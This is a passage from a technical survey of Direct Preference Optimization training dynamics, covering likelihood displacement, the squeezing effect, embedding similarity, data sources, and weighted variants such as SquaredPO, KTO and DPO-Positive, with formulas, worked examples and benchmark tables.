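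Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient is often the larger one. The softmax derivative may explain this, since it gives improbable tokens larger gradients than probable ones, and a longer response adds up more of them. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would widen the difference, since it makes those responses more probable and so shrinks their gradients. This fits an earlier finding, confirmed by Ren and Sutherland (2024) in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, that longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO makes the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fall further.

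The formula also allows both log-probabilities to rise, which Yuan and colleagues observed. When they trained on summaries of Reddit posts, both log-probabilities tended to fall in Llama-3 8B and to rise in Mistral 7B. The sign of $\lVert g_c\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r$ can also change within a single run. When Jian and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, this term started positive and later turned negative, and the chosen log-probability rose slowly and then declined, as the formula predicts.

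Shared wording is one source of overlap. Suppose both responses end with the same word, which the model gives a probability of 0.9 after the chosen opening and 0.6 after the rejected one, and the two contexts are so similar that they share logits. The chosen half of the gradient raises the word's logit by $1-0.9=0.1$ and the rejected half lowers it by $1-0.6=0.4$, so the word becomes less likely in both responses. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for responses that differ in one token, assuming that the shared words are likelier after the chosen opening. If the shared words were likelier after the rejected opening, their probabilities would rise by the same arithmetic.

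The idea was tested by training GPT-2 small to label tweets as positive or negative. When the answer was a single word, the chosen answer gained probability. When the same extra words followed the label in both answers, the chosen answer lost probability, with larger losses when there were more extra words. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were closely aligned, some almost perfectly.

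The experiment supports the role of shared words better than it supports the exact condition. The inner products in the longer answers never grew large enough to violate the condition, so the chosen answers should have gained probability, but they lost it. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. Interference between prompts may also contribute. The formula covers only one pair at a time, but the chosen answer for a happy tweet is the rejected answer for a sad one. Razin and colleagues show that such contradictions lower the probability of chosen responses.

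### The squeezing effect

Entanglement concerns the two responses in a pair, but Ren and Sutherland also tracked many other responses to the same prompts, including variants of the chosen and rejected ones. Every response they tracked became less likely during DPO. They argue that the lost probability went to whatever was already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect and prove that it occurs even in logistic regression, a model with a softmax and no hidden layers.

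It follows from the softmax derivative. Suppressing token $r$ with a step of size $s$ lowers its logit by $s(1-p_r)$ and raises the logit of every other token $k$ by $sp_k$. Likely tokens therefore get the largest lift. After subtracting the change in the softmax total, the log-probability of a bystander token changes by about

$$\Delta\log p_k\approx s\left(p_k+p_r-\sum_j p_j^2\right)$$

When training suppresses a token with probability $p_r$, any other token loses probability if its own probability $p_k$ is below $\sum_j p_j^2-p_r$. This threshold is high when the distribution has a sharp peak and when the suppressed token was already unlikely, the two conditions under which Ren and Sutherland say squeezing is worst.

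In this example, four tokens, A to D, have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The table gives the exact results of a step of size 1 that suppresses either D, the least likely token, or B, the second most likely.

| Token | Before | After suppressing D | After suppressing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.806 | 0.877 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

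Suppressing token D raises A's probability by 0.106. D started at only 0.02 and supplies 0.016 of that increase. The rest comes from B and C, neither of which was rejected. Suppressing B raises A's probability by more, 0.177, but about four fifths of that increase comes from B itself. If all four tokens start at 0.25, suppressing one raises the other three equally, so squeezing requires a starting distribution with a peak.

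This explains why the origin of the data should matter. The negative gradient often acts on tokens like D in off-policy responses, and more often on tokens like A and B in on-policy ones. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the shared weight never reaches zero, so the gradient keeps pushing the rejected response down.

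At the first token where the two responses differ, the chosen half of a DPO update cancels the rejected half's upward and downward pushes on tokens other than the chosen and rejected ones. Squeezing must therefore come from later positions, where no chosen token offsets the negative gradient. At each of the hundreds of such positions in a long rejected response, training raises the probability of the model's most likely continuation. Because contexts share parameters, some of that increase carries over to the chosen response's contexts.

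Mouiche and Bahi found the full pattern when they trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dialogue data. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, while the most likely response gained 5.85 log units, making it about 350 times as probable. Unrelated responses lost 27.55 log units, slightly more than the rejected responses did. Squeezing predicts this loss in unrelated responses, but entanglement within a pair would not.

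Squeezing can also happen while the chosen responses gain probability. Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the product of 11 and 12, sampled 500 answers, and trained on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely answer. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, but the omitted answer gained as well. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, DPO can reinforce the error without training on it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also links squeezing to models that repeat phrases, which resembles the strings of "when" that Rafailov and colleagues' unweighted baseline produced.

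### Similar hidden representations

Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments rule out several of these causes. Each run used a single prompt, and the responses had no shared words or later positions, but the probability of the chosen token still fell by 0.21 to 0.96 for every model and token pair they report. It also fell in models without prior supervised fine-tuning.

Their explanation starts from how a network computes logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$, and stores one vector $W_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. The logit of token $k$ is the inner product $W_k\cdot h$. A DPO step with token $c$ chosen and token $r$ rejected moves $h$ in the direction $W_c-W_r$. If the token vectors are held fixed, this changes the logit of any token $k$ in proportion to $W_k\cdot(W_c-W_r)$.

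A made-up example with one dimension shows how training can lower the logit of the preferred token. The dimension measures negation, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ by $1-2=-1$, so the logit of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. The model has learned to rank "No" above "Never" by becoming less negative overall. Much the same happened in OLMo-1B when "No" collapsed and "Yes" took its place. Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the mechanism only requires that the chosen and rejected vectors point in similar directions, so that subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share.

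For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden embeddings at every position. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen response and $H_r$ the sum along the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

This score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the chosen response's probability will fall. The derivation treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter and sets some coefficients to one because most of them were positive, so the score needs an empirical test.

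In one test, the score predicted how the probability of chosen responses would change. Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the scores in a set, the more probability its chosen responses lost, and in sets with low scores they gained probability. Neither edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one response into the other, nor the similarity of the two final hidden embeddings predicted the fall. The edit distance result is hard to explain by shared wording alone. In ordinary data, overlapping words seem to matter to the extent that they produce similar internal states.

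Response length also matters. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to $H_c\cdot H_r$. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

### Where the responses come from

Yan and colleagues compared the sources of data in their small network, using a starting probability of 0.12 to represent on-policy responses and 0.02 for off-policy ones. When both the chosen and rejected responses were on-policy, the best response peaked at about 0.6, and the two responses that never appeared in training gained little probability. They then trained Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese and English language model, for one epoch on maths problems. The chosen responses came from the model or from the dataset's solutions, and the rejected ones came from the model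 or from a weaker Qwen model. The table gives the changes in average log-probability per token and the share of test answers that got full marks from GPT-4. That share was 25.7% before this training.

| Chosen from | Rejected from | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9% |
| Dataset | Model | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2% |
| Model | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2% |
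| Dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6% |

Rejected responses lost probability in all four runs, and by far the least with on-policy data. The chosen responses matched the theories less closely. They fell only in the on-policy run and rose in the other three, including the run where neither response came from the model and squeezing should have been strong. When the chosen responses were the dataset's solutions and the rejected ones were the model's own, the chosen side gained twice as much per token as the rejected side lost, so the rejected side does not dominate in every run. One epoch may be too short for the chosen responses to start declining, since in the small network they also rose before they fell.

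The scores are weaker evidence for on-policy data than the probabilities are. With 2,000 test problems, the gap of 1.3 percentage points between the first and last rows could be due to chance. The differences were clearer for the smaller Baichuan2-13B, which got full marks on 6.0% of problems before training, 7.9% after training on the "on-policy" pairs, and 3.2% after training on pairs in which both responses came from elsewhere. But the "on-policy" responses were not really on-policy for the 13B model, because Yan and colleagues reused the ones written by the 33B model. The 13B model assigned them an average log-probability of −0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 for the 33B model.

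On-policy data can also do serious harm when the two responses are alike. Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then used DPO to train the same model to prefer refusals. The model already refused most of these prompts, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of them. The training instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on responses from a range of other models, with labels from human raters, caused no such fall. Neither did training on the 5% of the original pairs that were least similar by length-normalized CHES score. In these models, a clear contrast between the responses did more to prevent the fall than on-policy sampling did.

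Differences between models are just as large. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Mouiche and Bahi found that chosen responses lost 6.24 log units in Qwen1.5-7B and only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses gained 1.13.

### Readings that do not blame the weighting

Some fall in the chosen log-probability may be normal. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue this in *From r to Q\** (2024), a follow-up to the DPO paper. The reasoning rests on an identity. If one draws responses from the reference model and averages their log-ratios, the result is

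$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta\right)\le 0$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses teaches the reference model to produce similar ones, so the chosen responses are roughly samples from it. Their average log-ratio must then become negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model at all. For example, if the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the policy moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, with an average of −0.22.

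By the same identity, if both responses in a pair are independent samples from the reference model, the average chosen and rejected log-ratios add up to minus twice the divergence. On fresh pairs, rejected responses must therefore lose at least as many log units, on average, as chosen responses gain. Some dominance of the rejected side thus follows from the properties of probability distributions, and no choice of coefficients would remove it. But the identity doesn't determine the size of the fall, and it doesn't require chosen responses to fall when they are better than the average sample. It therefore does little to explain why a chosen token's probability would drop from 0.99 to 0.03.

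Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, attribute the problem to the divergence that DPO assumes. The RLHF objective penalises distance from the reference model. Many such penalties are sums over responses of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,f(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss is the same whether this sum covers every possible response or only those in the dataset. Minimising the loss therefore cannot guarantee a solution to the intended version of the objective, in which the penalty constrains the whole distribution.

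The dataset-only version has a bad optimum. The function $t\log t$ is lowest at $t=1/e\approx0.37$, so the penalty on a response in the dataset is smallest when its probability has fallen to 37% of its reference value. When the dataset holds two responses per prompt, some response outside it is likely to have at least as high a reward. If one does, then at the optimum both the chosen and the rejected response have at most 37% of their reference probability. To avoid this, $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues choose $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, whose minimum is at 1, and call the loss SquaredPO.

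Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs, once with DPO and once with SquaredPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept becoming less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of cases after one epoch but only 34.7% after four, while the rate for the SquaredPO model stayed near 51%. After one epoch, the two models performed about equally on general benchmarks.

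Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though they lost less. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on $f$ is necessary but not sufficient. Their theorem also covers only optimal solutions, not the path that training takes, so it cannot explain why both responses became more likely in Yuan and colleagues' run on Mistral 7B.

The success of SquaredPO also does not show that the divergence is the cause, because changing $f$ changes how much each response adds to the margin. At the $\beta=0.01$ used in these experiments, a rejected response whose log-probability has fallen by 6 adds 0.06 to the margin under DPO and $0.01\times6\times e^{6}\approx24$ under SquaredPO. Unless the chosen response has fallen about as far, the loss under SquaredPO is then practically zero and the pair has almost no further effect on training. SquaredPO thus gives the rejected log-probability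 something close to the floor that DPO lacks, so the same improvement would follow from the ceiling-and-floor argument.

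## Fixed coefficients for each side

The simplest way to change how DPO balances chosen and rejected responses is to multiply one side by a constant. The constant can go in three places, and its placement affects more than the ratio between the two sides.

### Three places for a coefficient

Write $\lambda_c$ for the chosen coefficient and $\lambda_r$ for the rejected one, with $g_c$ and $g_r$ again for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. If the coefficients go inside the logistic function, on the log-ratios, the loss and its gradient are

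$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m'),\quad m'=\beta(\lambda_c h_c-\lambda_r h_r),\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m')\left[\lambda_c g_c-\lambda_r g_r\right]$$

The coefficients appear in this gradient both on the chosen and rejected terms and in the shared weight, because the margin now depends on them.

Coefficients outside the logistic function multiply the two halves of the gradient and leave the ordinary margin $m$ alone:

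$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\lambda_c g_c-\lambda_r g_r\right]$$

The shared weight is the same as in DPO. To get this update, a developer has to put a stop-gradient on that weight. Unless $\lambda_c=\lambda_r$, the update is not the gradient of any function of the two log-ratios, because the two mixed second derivatives of such a function would be equal, and here they are in the ratio $\lambda_c$ to $\lambda_r$. Shen and colleagues' warning about updates with no underlying objective therefore applies here, but not to losses that score each response separately.

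The third option is to add a term for one side only, usually $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$ with a positive constant $\alpha$. The gradient becomes

$$-\left[\left(\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\alpha\right)g_c-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,g_r\right]$$

The shared weight keeps its formula, but it does not multiply the added part, which stays at full strength however wide the margin becomes.

The table applies all three to the pair from the first section, with $\beta=0.1$ and log-ratios of +2 and −8. The value of $\alpha$ makes the ratio between the sides 0.5 at this point in training.

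| Loss | Shared weight | Multiplier, chosen | Multiplier, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0269 | 0.0269 | 0.0269 |
| Rejected coefficient 0.5, inside | 0.0354 | 0.0354 | 0.0177 |
| Rejected coefficient 0.5, outside | 0.0269 | 0.0269 | 0.0134 |
| Added chosen term, α = 0.0269 | 0.0269 | 0.0538 | 0.0269 |

If halving the rejected response's coefficient inside the logistic function lowers the margin from 1.0 to 0.6, the push on that response weakens by only a third, and the push on the chosen one strengthens by about as much. This is because a smaller margin increases the gradient on both responses. At the first training step the log-ratios are zero, so applying the coefficient inside or outside the function gives identical updates. With the added term, the ratio of the rejected push to the chosen push changes during training, falling from 0.5 to 0.06 by the time the margin reaches 4.

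Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, point out that any loss computed from the two log-probabilities has a gradient of this form, with two coefficients multiplying the same two directions. Some losses have unequal coefficients though they aren't described that way. SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, divides each log-probability by the length of its response inside the logistic function. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the rejected coefficient is twice the chosen one.

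### A pair with no winner

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B many times and split evenly, so that the dataset contains the pair equally often in each order. Under DPO the two orders cancel at the start of training, and neither response moves. With unequal coefficients inside the logistic function, they don't cancel. When both responses have the same log-ratio $h$, the derivative of the average loss with respect to either one is

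$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\lambda_c-\lambda_r\right)\sigma\!\left(-\beta(\lambda_c-\lambda_r)h\right)$$

For a tied pair, training pushes both responses up if the chosen coefficient is larger and both down if the rejected coefficient is larger. With $\beta=0.1$ and coefficients of 1 and 0.5, the initial push on each response is 0.0125, a quarter of what DPO applies to each side of a new pair with a clear winner. This movement comes entirely from the coefficients, because the annotators judged only that neither response beats the other.

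The downward case is worse, because log-probabilities have no floor. As both responses become less likely, the loss on the tied pair goes to zero. By contrast, DPO's loss on a tie is at least $\log 2\approx0.693$, which it reaches when the model gives each order a probability of one half.

A loss below $\log 2$ on a tie means that the model gives both orders a probability above one half. No reward function can produce this under the Bradley–Terry model, where the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A always add up to one. With coefficients of 1 and 0.5 and a reward of 1 for both responses, each probability is $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$, and they add up to 1.24. The DPO derivation also fails at an earlier step, because the $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms no longer cancel when their coefficients differ. Losses of this type omit the remaining term, $(\lambda_c-\lambda_r)\beta\log Z(x)$.

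Fixed coefficients give up the single reward function, but they can make the loss penalise a fall in both log-ratios. Subtracting 5 from both leaves DPO's loss unchanged. With a rejected coefficient of 0.5 inside the logistic function, the same subtraction reduces the example's margin from 0.6 to 0.35, which increases the loss.

Coefficients outside the logistic function give a tied pair the same initial push as coefficients inside it, but that push never fades because the ordinary margin of a tied pair stays at zero.

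### How unequal the coefficients should be

Yuan and colleagues' inner-product condition assumes equal coefficients. With unequal ones, a small step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi_c\propto\lambda_c\lVert g_c\rVert^2-\lambda_r\,g_c\cdot g_r,\qquad \Delta\log\pi_r\propto\lambda_c\,g_c\cdot g_r-\lambda_r\lVert g_r\rVert^2$$

If the inner product is positive, requiring that the chosen response not fall and the rejected one not rise gives a range for the ratio of the coefficients:

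$$\frac{g_c\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_r}{\lambda_c}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}{g_c\cdot g_r}$$

In the earlier example, the squared norms are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5, so the range is 5/9 to 4/5. DPO's ratio of 1 is above this range, which is why the probabilities of both responses fell.

| Rejected-to-chosen ratio | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Change in gap |
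|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1.00 | −4.00 | +3.00 |
| 4/5 | 0.00 | −2.20 | +2.20 |
| 2/3 | +0.67 | −1.00 | +1.67 |
| 5/9 | +1.22 | 0.00 | +1.22 |
| 1/4 | +2.75 | +2.75 | 0.00 |
| 0 (chosen response only) | +4.00 | +5.00 | −1.00 |

The chosen response becomes less likely if the ratio is above the range, and the rejected response becomes more likely if the ratio is below it. Below 1/4, the rejected response rises faster than the chosen one, so training on the chosen response alone narrows the gap between them in this example. A lower ratio always leaves the chosen response more likely, and the gap smaller, than a higher ratio would.

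Chen, Wu and colleagues derive the same range with the ratio inverted and call it the disentanglement band. The band always exists, because the inner product of the two gradients cannot exceed the product of their lengths, but it narrows to a point as the gradients become parallel. They recommend using the band's centre on a logarithmic scale, $\lVert g_c\rVert/\lVert g_r\rVert$, which is 2/3 here, because it leaves the most room for random variation between steps.

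The range differs from pair to pair. If the squared norms are 9 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one, with the same inner product, the range is 5/4 to 9/5. A fixed ratio of 2/3 works for the first pair but makes both responses in the second more likely, so using one constant for a whole dataset is a compromise.

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested the range by rescaling the two sides during training to keep their ratio near the centre. They estimated the gradient norms from the model's output layer and smoothed them over steps. On Mistral-7B, this raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. The gain was large mainly because the baseline had broken down. It scored 22.7% on ARC, a science test with mostly four-option questions, which is below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. SimPO averaged 36.4 on the same benchmarks without rescaling. On Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary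 DPO trained normally, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3. Keeping the ratio within the range can therefore rescue a failing run, but these results are weak evidence that it improves one that already trains normally.

### A smaller coefficient on the rejected log-ratio

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected log-ratio inside the logistic function by a factor $f$ below one and keep the chosen coefficient at 1. They prove that the change in the chosen log-probability after one step differs from DPO's by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,g_c\cdot g_r$, and the change in the gap differs by an amount proportional to $(1-f)(g_c\cdot g_r-\lVert g_r\rVert^2)$. With $f=2/3$ in the example above, the chosen response gains $5/3$ and the gap loses $4/3$ relative to DPO, as the table shows.

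The proof uses the same shared weight for both losses. This is exact when the rejected log-ratio is zero, as it is at the first step. Later, the factor also changes the shared weight, so the trade-off may not follow the formula.

The sign of the inner product determines whether the chosen response benefits. For Llama 3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, and the expression for the gap was negative for 81.7%. The trade-off is therefore typical, but for more than a quarter of the pairs, a smaller factor slows the chosen response's rise.

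Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback with ten fixed factors from 0.5 to 0.95. At lower factors, chosen responses on the test set were more likely, and a smaller share of pairs had a positive margin. The table gives some of their scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for which GPT-4o graded the answers out of 10.

| Factor on rejected log-ratio | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
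|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Factors near 0.5 clearly hurt both models. The improvement over DPO is less certain, because factors of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 beat DPO on Llama but no fixed factor did on Qwen. The Llama scores also drop by 0.3 when the factor goes from 0.9 to 0.95 and then rise again at 1, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise.

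A small change in the factor had a much larger effect on probabilities. At 0.95, perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better.) The difference is 1.45 log units per token, or 289 over a 200-token response. With a factor of 0.95 and $\beta=0.1$, a fall of 289 in both log-ratios reduces the margin by 1.45. The perplexity result confirms that the factor prevents displacement, but not that it improves the answers, because the chosen responses in UltraFeedback are not the only good ones. Yang and colleagues' head-to-head comparison has a similar limitation, because they told the judge to consider which answer was closer to the dataset's reference answer.

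With a factor of 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text. This is unsurprising given the arithmetic for tied pairs, because when the factor is above 1, the loss rewards lowering the probabilities of both responses together and doesn't limit how far they fall.

### Separate weights for good and bad examples

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses, puts its weights outside the logistic function. Each training example is a single response with the label desirable or undesirable, so pairs are unnecessary, though a developer can split pairs into two examples. Let $u=\beta(h-z_0)$, where $h$ is the response's log-ratio and $z_0$, under a stop-gradient, is an estimate of the policy's divergence from the reference model. The loss is $\lambda_D\,\sigma(-u)$ for a desirable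 response and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(u)$ for an undesirable one. The gradients are

$$-\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)\,g\qquad\text{and}\qquad+\lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)\,g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of that response's log-probability. There is no shared weight. Each response has its own, $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ do not affect it. It peaks at 1/4 when $u=0$ and shrinks in both directions, to 0.018 at $u=\pm4$. Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a desirable example that the model finds very unlikely may have the wrong label. The drawback, which they concede, is that KTO can ignore examples that are hard but correct. By the same formula, a good response whose probability has already collapsed gets little help to recover.

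KTO handles disagreement between labels more cleanly than coefficients inside the logistic function do. If a share $p$ of the labels for a response are desirable, the net push on it is proportional to $p\lambda_D-(1-p)\lambda_U$, because both labels carry the same weight $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$. The two coefficients therefore set the share of desirable labels above which training raises a response. With equal coefficients that share is 50%, and a response with evenly split labels gets no net push. With $\lambda_D=1.5$ and $\lambda_U=1$, it is 40%.

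Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for contradictory preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and $\beta=0.1$. The optimal DPO policy still favours B if the reference model makes B more than $(0.6/0.4)^{10}\approx58$ times as likely as A, a difference of about 4 log units, which is modest for long responses. The optimal KTO policy with equal weights always produces A.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends choosing the weights on desirable and undesirable examples, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, so that $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ is between 1 and 3/2, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of each kind of example. When those numbers are equal, the ratio of the rejected weight to the chosen weight is between 2/3 and 1. The paper suggests that most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones, and that weighting the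 undesirable side more heavily may suit tasks such as preventing toxic text. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, lists a default of 1 for both weights and gives a narrower range, 1 to 4/3.

The published tests give little support for going above 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7B model on UltraFeedback with $\lambda_U=1$ and several values of $\lambda_D$. GSM8K has grade-school maths problems, HumanEval has programming tasks, and BIG-Bench Hard has varied reasoning tasks.

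| Loss | GSM8K | HumanEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, desirable weight 0.5 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| KTO, 0.75 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| KTO, 1 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| KTO, 1.33 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| KTO, 2 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 |

Equal weights did best on two of the three tests, and a weight of 1.33 on desirable responses, well within the recommended range, lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 7 points. KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K also came with equal weights, so something else must explain it. The lead may come from how KTO shrinks the weight of responses that are ranked very badly or very well. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the logistic function in the loss with its logarithm, which stops the weight from shrinking for badly ranked examples, the GSM8K score fell by 11 points.

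The weights are more useful for lopsided data. In another experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples before training Llama-7B. They set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, and the model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full data.

### Extra pressure on the chosen response

A common remedy for displacement is to combine the DPO loss with a supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this for maths problems in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled 30 solutions per GSM8K problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained on the pairs with $\beta=0.1$ and a weight of $\alpha=1$ on the fine-tuning loss.

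| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen solutions only | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on chosen solutions | 60.3% |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 73.1% |

Three further rounds, each with newly sampled pairs, raised accuracy to 81.6%. The probability of the chosen solutions fell under plain DPO but rose with the added term. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone also raised the probability of the incorrect ones, almost to the same level, as in the bottom row of the table of ratios. The combined loss needs both parts, and training with one after the other did not work as a substitute.

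Cho and colleagues object that the added likelihood term dominates the DPO term. The multiplier on the chosen gradient is $\beta\sigma(-m)+\alpha$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$ in its example code. With these values, DPO contributes less than 0.1 to the multiplier, since $\sigma$ is always below 1, and the likelihood term contributes more than ten times as much. The ratio is 20 at the first step and 37 at a margin of 1. The likelihood term's weight also stays constant throughout training, so Cho and colleagues expect the policy to overfit the chosen responses and drift from the reference model.

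The arithmetic is correct for the loss as Cho and colleagues write it, but Pang and colleagues divide the likelihood term by the length of the response. For a 200-token solution, this reduces the term's multiplier from 1 to 0.005. At the first step, DPO's multiplier on the chosen response is 0.05, ten times as large. The likelihood term's multiplier becomes the larger one only when the margin exceeds about 2.9. So for this version, the objection is correct about late training, but the reverse is true early on.

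The length-normalised term also moves the ratio of the two sides through the useful range. In the example with norms of 4 and 9, with the gradients held fixed, the ratio starts at 0.91, above the range. It falls to 4/5 at a margin of 1.4 and to 5/9 at a margin of 2.7, after which the rejected response starts to rise. Chen, Wu and colleagues found this overshoot in practice with CPO, which combines a likelihood term with a DPO-like loss without a reference model. CPO often reached or crossed the edge where both responses rise.

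DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies extra pressure only when the chosen response has lost probability. It subtracts a penalty inside the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta h_c-\beta h_r-\lambda\max(0,-\beta h_c)\right)$$

When $h_c$ is positive, the penalty is zero and the loss is DPO. When $h_c$ is negative, the expression in brackets becomes $\beta(1+\lambda)h_c-\beta h_r$, so the penalty is simply a chosen coefficient of $1+\lambda$. The gradient is then

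$$-\beta\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta(1+\lambda)h_c+\beta h_r\right)\left[(1+\lambda)g_c-g_r\right]$$

The penalty also increases the shared weight by reducing the margin. In the running example, values of $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 0.8 put the ratio inside the useful range. A larger value raises the probabilities of both responses, but only until the chosen one returns to its reference probability and the penalty becomes zero.

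Cho and colleagues argue that the penalty becomes substantial only as the chosen probability approaches zero. This describes the penalty's size, but its gradient has the full coefficient as soon as $h_c$ is negative. Their other criticism is sounder. Once the chosen response returns to its reference probability, the loss is ordinary DPO again and can keep decreasing just by making the rejected response less likely. In their small simulation, the chosen response to one prompt ended almost exactly at its reference probability, as expected from a penalty that switches off there.

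They also compared the losses on language models. IFEval tests whether a model follows 541 prompts with checkable instructions.

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once on small test sets, so none of the differences from DPO is convincing. They did not see the 11-point gain that Pang and colleagues got from the likelihood term. The two results don't contradict each other, because Pang and colleagues used a model over a hundred times larger and trained it on its own solutions rather than a fixed public dataset. In a longer run of 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, the likelihood term pushed the chosen probability towards 1 and the policy far from the reference model, as Cho and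 colleagues had predicted. DPO also moved the policy far from the reference model, while DPO-Positive kept it close.

### A floor under the rejected response

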